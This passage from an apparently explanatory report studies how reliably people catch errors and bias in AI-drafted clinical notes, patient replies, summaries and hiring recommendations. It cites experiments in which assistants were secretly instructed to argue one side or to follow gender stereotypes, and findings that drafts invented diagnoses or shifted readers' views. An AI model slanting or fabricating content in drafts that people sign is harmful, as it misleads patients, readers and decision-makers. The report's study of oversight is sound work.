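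Experience gave complete protection on this measure, although three people are too few to settle the question. People who already know the answer have less to learn from AI, whether it is right or wrong. The novices also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a larger comparison in Singapore, shows a similar pattern in the benefits: AI raised the share of cancers that junior residents found from 56.9% to 61.6%, and senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%, while the consultants' gain, from 68.5% to 70.5%, could be due to chance.

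Experts can also give an AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists did this, and that the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

Unlike a false alarm, a cancer that the AI misses leaves no mark on the image for the reader to inspect, and a University of Nottingham team found that this kind of error did far more harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, in which ten readers examined the same mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%. Where it had raised a false alarm, they were better at clearing the healthy cases than they had been alone (39% against 21%).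 Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less often, and for slightly less time, at the cancers the AI had missed. In the terms used for text, these readers were resisting commission errors but making omission errors. A housing expert who would challenge the 41% could likewise fail to notice that the note omits the late benefit payments.

### When reviewers correct the machine more than a colleague

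*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to the Greek one. Four radiologists gave second readings of 220 women's mammograms. The first reading came from an AI in about half the cases and from one of five other radiologists in the rest. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

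Goulas and colleagues put two different labels on the same wrong mark, so only the label could affect the result. Sossavi and colleagues instead used real errors made by an AI and by people, and the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Many were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits. The second readers corrected 63% of those involving the larger deposits, but only 21% of the AI's false alarms about benign masses. Half of the time, the second readers didn't know whether a person or the AI had gone first, so the AI label can't fully explain why they corrected the AI more readily.

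Second readers' correction rate did rise, though, by about two-fifths when they were told who had made the first reading. Anyone who passes a draft to a colleague can easily say that an AI wrote it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, but the paper reports lower final accuracy when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

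The same study also gives a rare full count of the errors that professional second readers corrected and introduced. In 1,760 pairs of readings, each pair covering one breast, the first reader was wrong 446 times. The second readers corrected 213 of those errors, or 48%, but turned 68 correct readings into wrong ones. The formula p(1 − d) leaves out these new errors, which here offset almost a third of the corrections.

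### Estate agents and the listed price

In medicine, the reviewer can in principle discover the truth, but valuing a house leaves more room for judgement. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale used house valuation to test whether professionals resist anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent twenty minutes looking round a house, with a ten-page packet of the information they would normally use. The packets for a given house were identical except for the listed price. For a house with an official appraisal of $135,000, agents who saw a listed price of $119,900 valued it at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754.

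Psychologists express the strength of such an effect as an anchoring index, the difference between the average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

(128,754 − 114,204) / (149,900 − 119,900) = 0.485.

The listed price moved these agents' valuations about halfway towards it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the price and 1 means copying it. Only one agent in ten named the price among their three main considerations. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, reports that the agents relied on the price just as heavily as the students who also took part. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

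Sellers usually know something about their houses, so it can be reasonable to give a listed price some weight. The same is true of a figure in an AI's draft. Organisations should worry, however, that the agents did not know how much weight they had given the price. If reviewers can't report what influenced them, their answers to "did you check this independently?" will be sincere but unreliable.

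Later studies differ on how much expertise helps. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, measured an anchoring index of 67% for agents and 86% for students, which suggests some protection. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, found an index of 46% among 170 Polish property professionals and concluded that experience made no difference. But their test could easily have missed a difference, because they checked whether experience was associated with valuing the flat too high or too low across both groups combined. If experienced people had resisted both anchors, their valuations would have been less inflated in one group and less depressed in the other, and the two effects would have tended to cancel out. A better test would compare the index for novices with that for veterans.

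### What "senior" can mean

An organisation that promises review by senior staff may be offering subject knowledge, practice at checking, or rank. One person often has all three, but each serves a different purpose in a review.

Subject knowledge lets a reviewer recognise an error without looking anything up. This is most likely why the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices did. Such knowledge helps less when the error is in reasoning that the subject doesn't teach. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which doctors saw patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to a treatment. Patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. The Greek teachers had both subject knowledge and a list of the right answers,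 and still left much of the error uncorrected.

Checking is a separate skill from subject expertise, and many experts have had little practice at it. Someone can run housing services for twenty years without comparing a summary with its source line by line. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study had reviewed ten sample cases beforehand and read a page on the AI's typical failures, which may have helped them correct its mistakes. General instruction about AI seems less useful. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, and Requarth describes another study in which people who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

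Repetition alone isn't enough either. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study of unaided reading, radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week correctly cleared 74.6% of normal mammograms, and those who read 101 to 200 cleared 58.8%. Busy readers may differ from others, so this does not show that a heavy caseload makes people worse, but it gives little reason to assume that whoever has approved the most drafts is the best at reviewing them. Estate agents value houses constantly, but the listed price also affects the sale price, so they may never learn from the sale how far the listing misled them. They lack the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had. The tasks in studies of student and professional translators are closer to editing prose than any of these.

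None of these experiments varied the reviewer's rank, which gives the authority to refuse and can also carry legal duties, as it did for the lawyer in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*. Answering for the result can make some people less willing to overrule a machine. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. A head of housing who fears having to explain why the department overrode its software may be similarly reluctant. If the junior colleague helped to run the tenants' survey, they are also more likely than the head to remember that the figure was 14%.

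## How clinicians review AI-drafted notes and messages

A doctor who checks an AI's note of a consultation was in the room for it, so an error may contradict something the doctor remembers. The housing employee who helped to run the tenants' survey was in much the same position.

Software often called an AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a visit note from it. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the medical record that other clinicians rely on. Other software drafts replies to the messages patients send through an online portal, using the message and parts of the patient's record. The clinician starts from either the draft or a blank page, then sends the reply.

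Both arrangements meet more of the conditions for meaningful oversight than the junior colleague's light edit of the housing note. The reviewer has medical training, can change or discard anything, and is responsible for the result. Australian safety guidance, for instance, makes the clinician responsible for the accuracy of a scribe's notes (Bala, 2026, *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*). But the reviewer may not have enough time, or a source to check the draft against. Memory of a consultation fades, and the right reply to a message may depend on a question that nobody has yet asked the patient.

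### Errors in draft notes at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, volunteered to try an AI scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. They assessed 356 of the drafts for a study by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They used a short form that covered four types of error, and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (a risk of serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected).

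| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something really said, but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts contained at least one error rated 4 or 5, and the other 94.7% had no serious errors. One of the nineteen recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned. Others gave the wrong instructions for metformin, a diabetes drug, or left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. About a third of all the drafts contained an error of any severity.

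The 94.7% figure is probably somewhat too high. The physicians judged drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours later, and the study could not count errors they overlooked. They were also early adopters, and most assessed fewer drafts than the researchers asked for.

The form may have helped these physicians notice omissions, however, because it asked directly whether anything was missing. Omissions are usually hard to notice, yet they were the errors the physicians reported most often. A doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic gets no such prompt. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so a hospital could ask its doctors about omissions fairly often.

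### What edits can and cannot measure

The assessments covered drafts, so they do not show how many errors reached patients' records. The only information about how the physicians edited the drafts comes from the scribe's vendor, which supplied data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) without changing anything.

Bala, who works for a medical billing company, treats these figures as evidence of declining scrutiny. But they could just as well result from doctors reading sound notes and signing them, since the physicians found no errors worth a deduction in 68% of the assessed drafts.

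Suppose the same percentages apply to 1,000 notes. About 53 drafts contain a serious error, and doctors sign 149 notes unedited. If they leave only sound notes alone, none of the 53 is among the 149. If they are careless in the worst possible way, all 53 are. If leaving a note unedited has nothing to do with its quality, the overlap is about eight:

1,000 × 0.053 × 0.149 ≈ 8.

The pilot's published figures are compatible with any of these. The unedited rate also doesn't show whether doctors caught any serious errors in the other 851 notes, which they did edit. A doctor who corrects a spelling but overlooks the aspirin has still signed a note with a serious error. A hospital could therefore have an unedited rate of zero and miss every serious error.

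The amount of editing is no better as a measure. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed, but they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors changed 8%, although some of their drafts scored badly. Individual physicians' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The specialist sample is small and comes from only a few doctors, but these differences suggest that many edits reflect how a doctor likes to write.

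To measure what the review misses, a hospital would have to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. Someone other than the treating doctor would check the draft against the recording and list its serious errors, then look for them in the signed note. If the drafts contained N serious errors and M of them survived, the detection rate would be

d = 1 − M/N.

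The assessor should also count errors that the doctor introduced. At the rate found at UC Davis, a sample of 1,000 visits would yield only about 53 faulty drafts, so producing this one figure would take a lot of work. Taylor and colleagues suggest a partial version, in which several reviewers assess notes against transcripts. In the meantime, a sudden rise in a doctor's unedited rate is a reasonable prompt to look at that doctor's notes, as they propose.

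*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research on an older technology, speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is strong evidence that review can work, but speech-recognition errors may be unusually easy to catch because many of them are nonsense. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch clinic reports that its AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught an error that a tired reader could easily take for real advice. After a patient described their cancer treatment, the cardiology draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

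### Replies that clinicians mostly decline to use

Stanford Health Care ran one of the first trials of AI-drafted replies in summer 2023, with 162 clinicians over five weeks. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. On average, clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available, and they still took around four and a half minutes per reply. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, scores for workload and exhaustion fell. The trial had no control group, so novelty may explain part of the fall, but people may also feel relieved not to start from a blank page, even when the draft saves them no time.

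Clinicians at Stanford turned down four drafts in five, which suggests that they were exercising judgement. They could start a blank reply with one click, whereas rejecting a draft in the earlier housing example meant filling in a form for ten minutes. The usage rate doesn't show whether the drafts they used were sound.

Later studies found much the same. In one that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. They tended to keep the AI's pleasantries and change the substance, which is roughly the opposite of light editing. This kind of attention is necessary because, in a simulation with cancer patients' messages, about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging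 through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit them, and saved time only in some places.

AI drafts saved clinicians at a large health system in New York about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. However, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. That is four unused drafts for every reply, so a clinician who glanced at each one for five seconds would lose the 20 seconds saved.

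### What the Dartmouth study compared

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), presented in July, helps to explain why the drafts need so much work. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies, involving 10,105 patients of a rural American health system, and set nearly all of them aside for training models. They tested the drafts on three sets totalling 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. For 300 of the messages they used the reply the patient had received, and for the rest they paid clinicians to write one.

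In this study, a separate AI model compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have had to delete and add. The model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. No clinician edited a draft. According to the paper, the hospital did not allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the impression that the portal already used AI to draft replies.

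The drafts and the replies differed most in how often they asked questions. These are the shares of messages containing each type of content, with the AI column averaged over three small models that had no special instructions:

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
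| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models tended to give explanations and recommendations when a clinician would first have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Light editing would have improved the wording of the AI's dietary advice but would not have added the question about pregnancy.

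The best large commercial model did only moderately well at this drafting task, even when told what good replies contain. About 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wrote. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% less editing than writing from scratch would take.

Clinicians did not match each other closely either. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of the mismatch comes from differences of judgement and taste between competent people, so a low score does not mean that a draft is full of errors. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but they are unlikely to score much higher unless they learn the individual clinician's preferences.

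### When editing takes longer than writing

A draft saves time only if reading and pruning it takes less time than typing the part it got right. If R is the share of the intended reply that the draft already contains, the condition is

reading time + deleting time < R × writing time.

The replies that patients received in the Dartmouth data averaged 55 words, which take 82 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Suppose the AI's draft is three times as long, as Hu and colleagues report for one study. Reading it takes 41 seconds at 240 words a minute. With R at 43%, the draft saves 35 seconds of typing, so the clinician loses about 6 seconds, not counting the time spent deleting text.

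The speeds are illustrative, and the condition leaves out the time spent deciding what to write, which a good draft may shorten. Still, the condition suggests that shorter drafts would help as much as more accurate ones. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the Dartmouth researchers, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if clinicians edited less than 30% of a draft. The team has not yet timed real clinicians editing drafts.

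### Minutes spent and minutes needed

Measured review times are rare for visit notes too. *For the record* reports a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. A fifteen-minute consultation at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute produces about 2,250 words, which take more than nine minutes to read. Even a fairly careful edit therefore takes about half the time needed to read the transcript once, and comparing the transcript with the note would take longer still.

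Doctors don't need to read the whole transcript, since they remember much of the visit. They are more likely to notice an invented diagnosis than an omission, though. A sensible compromise would be to check the doses, diagnoses and follow-up plans against the transcript, which might take a minute or two, and then ask what else the patient came in worried about.

AI scribes save too little time for clinicians to review drafts much more closely than this. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) describes an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time. Reading two transcripts in full would take up those 13 minutes.

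Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes, enough to read ten. They have the most time to gain, but they also have the least experience to help them check the notes. Raka and colleagues report that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the AI notes they sign, and they found no course on AI scribes at the 25 American medical schools they looked at. They propose giving trainees simulated consultations followed by notes with planted errors, which would also measure how often trainees catch them. Later exercises would use notes that are factually correct but emphasize the wrong things, which trainees can't judge until they know what matters clinically.

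Social workers face longer conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, spoke to 39 of them across 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, said some spent a few minutes checking an AI's transcript or summary and others spent hours. Parker (2026) adds in *Scribe and prejudice?* that nobody yet knows how much checking is enough. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, says in its summary of the research that some staff under extreme time pressure skimmed the text and pasted it into the case system.

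These review times are self-reported. Still, an hour's home visit produces some 9,000 words, which take over half an hour to read, so anyone who finishes in a few minutes is checking the text against memory. That can be enough to catch a glaring error, and social workers told the researchers that they had caught garbled names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. But memory is a weak basis for checking a document that may be used as evidence. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools poses "significant risks" for family justice. A judge who reads such a document sees a professional's name on it but cannot tell from it whether the check took three minutes or an hour.

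Parker argues that employers should reserve some of the saved time for review. One team leader in the study thought managers might instead use it to raise caseloads. Staff would then still sign every document but lose the time to check it.

### The notes people write themselves

AI scribes also have real benefits. Before their introduction, social workers spent only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people in their care, and those the institute interviewed were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. The trial described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* randomly assigned doctors to one of two scribes or to usual care, and time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% among users of one of the products. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, although the studies varied widely and were mostly of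 low quality.

An AI draft also doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement, because people make mistakes in their own notes. If h is the share of notes with a serious error when doctors write them unaided, a scribe with review makes the record safer when

p(1 − d) < h,

where p(1 − d) is again the share still faulty after review. With p at 5.3%, as at UC Davis, and an assumed h of 2%, doctors would need to catch about 62% of the faulty drafts. The pilot measured neither h nor d, so it can't settle whether the scribe made the records better or worse.

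Studies comparing the quality of AI and human notes have had mixed results. In *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, 18 clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 blinded raters scored the human notes higher for every visit. But clinicians writing notes for a study have more time than those in a busy clinic, and nobody had edited the AI notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a comparison covering 710 visits in real emergency departments. The AI-assisted notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children, and physicians had to add more text themselves.

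Patients who can see their notes can also review them. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, a watchdog for health service users, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Guillaud (2026) reports in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that patients were often the ones who noticed. Patients know whether they have diabetes, for example, and don't depend on the doctor's memory of the visit, so they may well catch errors the doctor missed. For this to protect anyone, patients need a simple way to report errors and someone who will correct them. Healthwatch England wants the health service to provide both.

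## Whether writers notice slant in AI suggestions

A patient who reads an AI's note can see at once that it is wrong about diabetes. Slant is harder to catch because, as in the opening of the housing note, every sentence may be true. Suppose the city's survey covered 1,000 households and found 140 of them behind on their rent, by £1,500 on average. In 90 cases the arrears began with a late benefit payment, 8 households had stopped paying on principle, and the other 42 gave a mixture of reasons. Here are two invented summaries of those facts:

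> About one household in seven is behind on its rent, and tenants owe the city £210,000. Some said in the survey that they had stopped paying on principle.

About six households in seven are up to date with their rent. Most of the others fell behind when a benefit payment came late.

A reviewer who checks each statement in both summaries against the survey will find no errors. But the first summary devotes one of its two sentences to 8 households and leaves out what happened to the 90. To notice this, the reviewer has to compare the emphasis of the whole summary with that of the whole survey, and when the right balance is arguable, it is easy to leave the draft as it is.

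Slant can also come from a word or two. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) includes two real summaries of one BBC article. The human-written summary lists the animals, such as donkey and water buffalo, whose meat ended up in South African burgers and sausages. The AI's version describes a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". An editor would probably fix the silly phrase "that contain animals" but leave "scandal" in place.

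### How often AI summaries change the framing

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. It switched between positive and negative in no more than 4% of cases for any model. In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral. The models were small or already old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. Tone is also a crude measure of framing, because a summary can keep the tone of the survey and still drop the late benefit payments.

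Pastorino and Moosavi used a broader definition. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through some interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission or loaded wording. Three AI models classified 15,499 one-sentence summaries by vote, and experts checked 320 of the results. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" classifications but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had classified as unframed, so the researchers adjusted their estimates. Larger models such as GPT-4 often framed a higher share of their summaries than people did, but people still framed about 53% of theirs in political news and 31% in health and science. The measure doesn't show whether the article had the same framing, so a framed summary might still be faithful to it.

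A much larger audit of current products is more reassuring. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser to produce 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. An AI model then rated the political slant of every article and summary. It rated 39% of the articles as slanted to the left or right. About 31% of those articles got a less slanted summary, and 95% of the neutral ones got a neutral summary. The summaries also toned down 56% of the articles that expressed anger. An editor who wants neutral copy may have less slant to remove from the AI's summary than from the original article.

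However, the toning down was uneven between the parties. It affected 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of hostile ones. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. At these rates, 1,000 favourable and 1,000 hostile articles about Republicans would yield 588 favourable summaries and 774 hostile ones, turning an even balance into roughly three to four. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how the original articles expressed their views. Someone reviewing the summaries one at a time would have little reason to object, because each is either as slanted as its source or less so, and the imbalance appears only when many summaries are counted.

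*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results on one of four debated topics ended up closer to the summary's position than people who saw none.

### Writing with a one-sided assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of slanted suggestions on people who were still writing. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the now outdated GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

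People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the hostile assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Yet they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted the text by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people, but even the slower writers produced noticeably slanted text.

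The writers' own attitudes shifted less than their text did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is small, while the text shifted by 0.5. The survey took place in the same session as the writing, so the change in attitudes may have faded within days. For an organisation that publishes the text, the shift in the text is the one that matters, and it remains after publication.

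Few of the writers objected to the slant. Of those whose views the assistant probably supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose views it probably contradicted. These percentages may understate how many noticed the slant, because a person can see that a suggestion is one-sided and still find it reasonable. Most writers also did not believe the assistant had changed their argument.

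Mor Naaman, who took part in that research, studied the question again with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others in a paper that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons. Those who received biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the one in ChatGPT did not help. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings failed both before and after the writing, and that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

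A half-point shift is only halfway from "not sure" to the next answer, so it does not amount to a conversion. But the shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. If reviewing works similarly, a reviewer who deletes a slanted sentence protects readers from it but may still judge the rest of the draft a little differently for having read it.

Some slant is invisible in a single text even to a reader who is looking for it. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had 123 university students each write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the graduate's name and pronouns. A program then counted the share of sentences that described the graduate as driven, independent or accomplished. These are the average differences between plans for men and plans for women:

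| Help with writing | Men's share minus women's share |
|---|---|
| None | 12 percentage points |
| Neutral AI | 3 points |
| AI instructed to follow gender stereotypes | 24 points |

The biased assistant did almost all of its harm to the women's plans, which left out achievements that the men's plans mentioned. Each student wrote only one plan, so none could see the gap. A supervisor who read one of the women's plans would see a pleasant description of a woman who works well with others.

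The unaided students' 12 points show that people can introduce slant without AI. The neutral assistant may have reduced the slant, but each group had only about twenty plans for each sex, too few to be sure. An organisation could look for this kind of slant by running the same facts through its software with the names swapped and comparing the drafts. Whoever manages the software would need to do this, because a person with one draft and twenty minutes can't.

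### Editing an AI's version of one's own opinion

The assistants in these experiments were biased on purpose. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and gave people a task much closer to review. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating, then in bullet points and finally in a paragraph. An AI then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

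The text described these reviewers' own opinions, so they had the best possible source to check it against. But they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly by a few words, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Other people then rated both versions without knowing AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. When asked separately how acceptable various changes would be, the writers gave an average score of 35 to seeming more extreme and 81 to seeming clearer.

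Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. The low editing rate alone would not prove this, because some unedited paragraphs may have needed no change. About half of the people who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Calling the difference between the two versions a distortion assumes that people's own paragraphs convey their views correctly, but people who write badly may seem less certain than they are. Participants also had nothing at stake. Still, most had said they did not want to seem more extreme, and then approved texts that made them seem so to readers.

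In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up, before editing and again before choosing, warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than the others. A likely reason is that the warning describes an average. A shift of 4.5 points is calculated from thousands of ratings, and a writer looking at one paragraph cannot tell whether the AI made that one too extreme.

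Changing the AI's output worked better. In a further study, the researchers generated several versions of each paragraph and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%, partly because the selected text made them seem less confident. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position made no reliable difference. Averaged over twenty scales, the AI changed readers' impressions by 10.5 points when it had only a rating and by 4.8 when it rewrote the person's own paragraph. Staff who write a rough draft themselves and have the AI rewrite it should therefore have less slant to find.

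Reviewers can't correct for this by making every draft milder. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI for an essay on whether money buys happiness were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people without AI. AI seems to have made opinions stronger in the earlier task but more neutral in this one.

Softer wording may not achieve much. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI replaced words in opinion articles from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, to make them more acceptable to conservatives. Conservative readers found the new versions no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals. The researchers suspect that readers respond more to how an article frames its argument than to individual words, which are what light editing changes. In the first housing summary, a light editor might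 change "stopped paying" to "withheld payment", but the summary would still omit the 90 households.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

Hiring is a clear test of whether people correct a biased machine, because researchers can make the candidates equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States pick three of five applicants to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equivalent qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants did this for four jobs, with four minutes for each. They chose unaided for the first job and saw recommendations from a simulated AI for the other three. When its bias was "moderate", the AI either favoured white candidates at the rates real models had, or favoured the non-white candidates at those same rates.

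Anyone who passed over the unqualified applicant had to choose either two white candidates and one other or the reverse. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People chose two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
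| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People's choices matched those of the moderately biased AI almost exactly, and they resisted the severely biased AI only a little. Without AI, they chose evenly, so their own prejudice is unlikely to explain the slant.

The most effective remedy in the experiment was a neutral AI. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) also reports that bias dropped by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. The paper itself supports a weaker claim, that people who took the test first chose in a less stereotyped way overall. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result is also averaged over every kind of recommendation, including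 no recommendation, so it does not show that the test helped anyone resist a biased AI.

Choosing candidates differs from editing text in ways that affect the result. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so no single choice was wrong, and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. An editor who has the survey can find out that most arrears began with late payments, and can rewrite the sentence instead of choosing between two options. However, the severe bias was visible, since the AI recommended either only white applicants or no white applicants for a given job, while a slanted summary doesn't show what it left out. The experiment is most relevant to choices of emphasis, such as which of two true findings to put first, where both options are defensible and the AI has already picked one.

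Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's recommendations and then searched for more people. Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, these recruiters could look beyond what the AI offered, much as a reviewer with the full survey can look for a finding that the draft omits.

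### Reviewers who disagree with the draft

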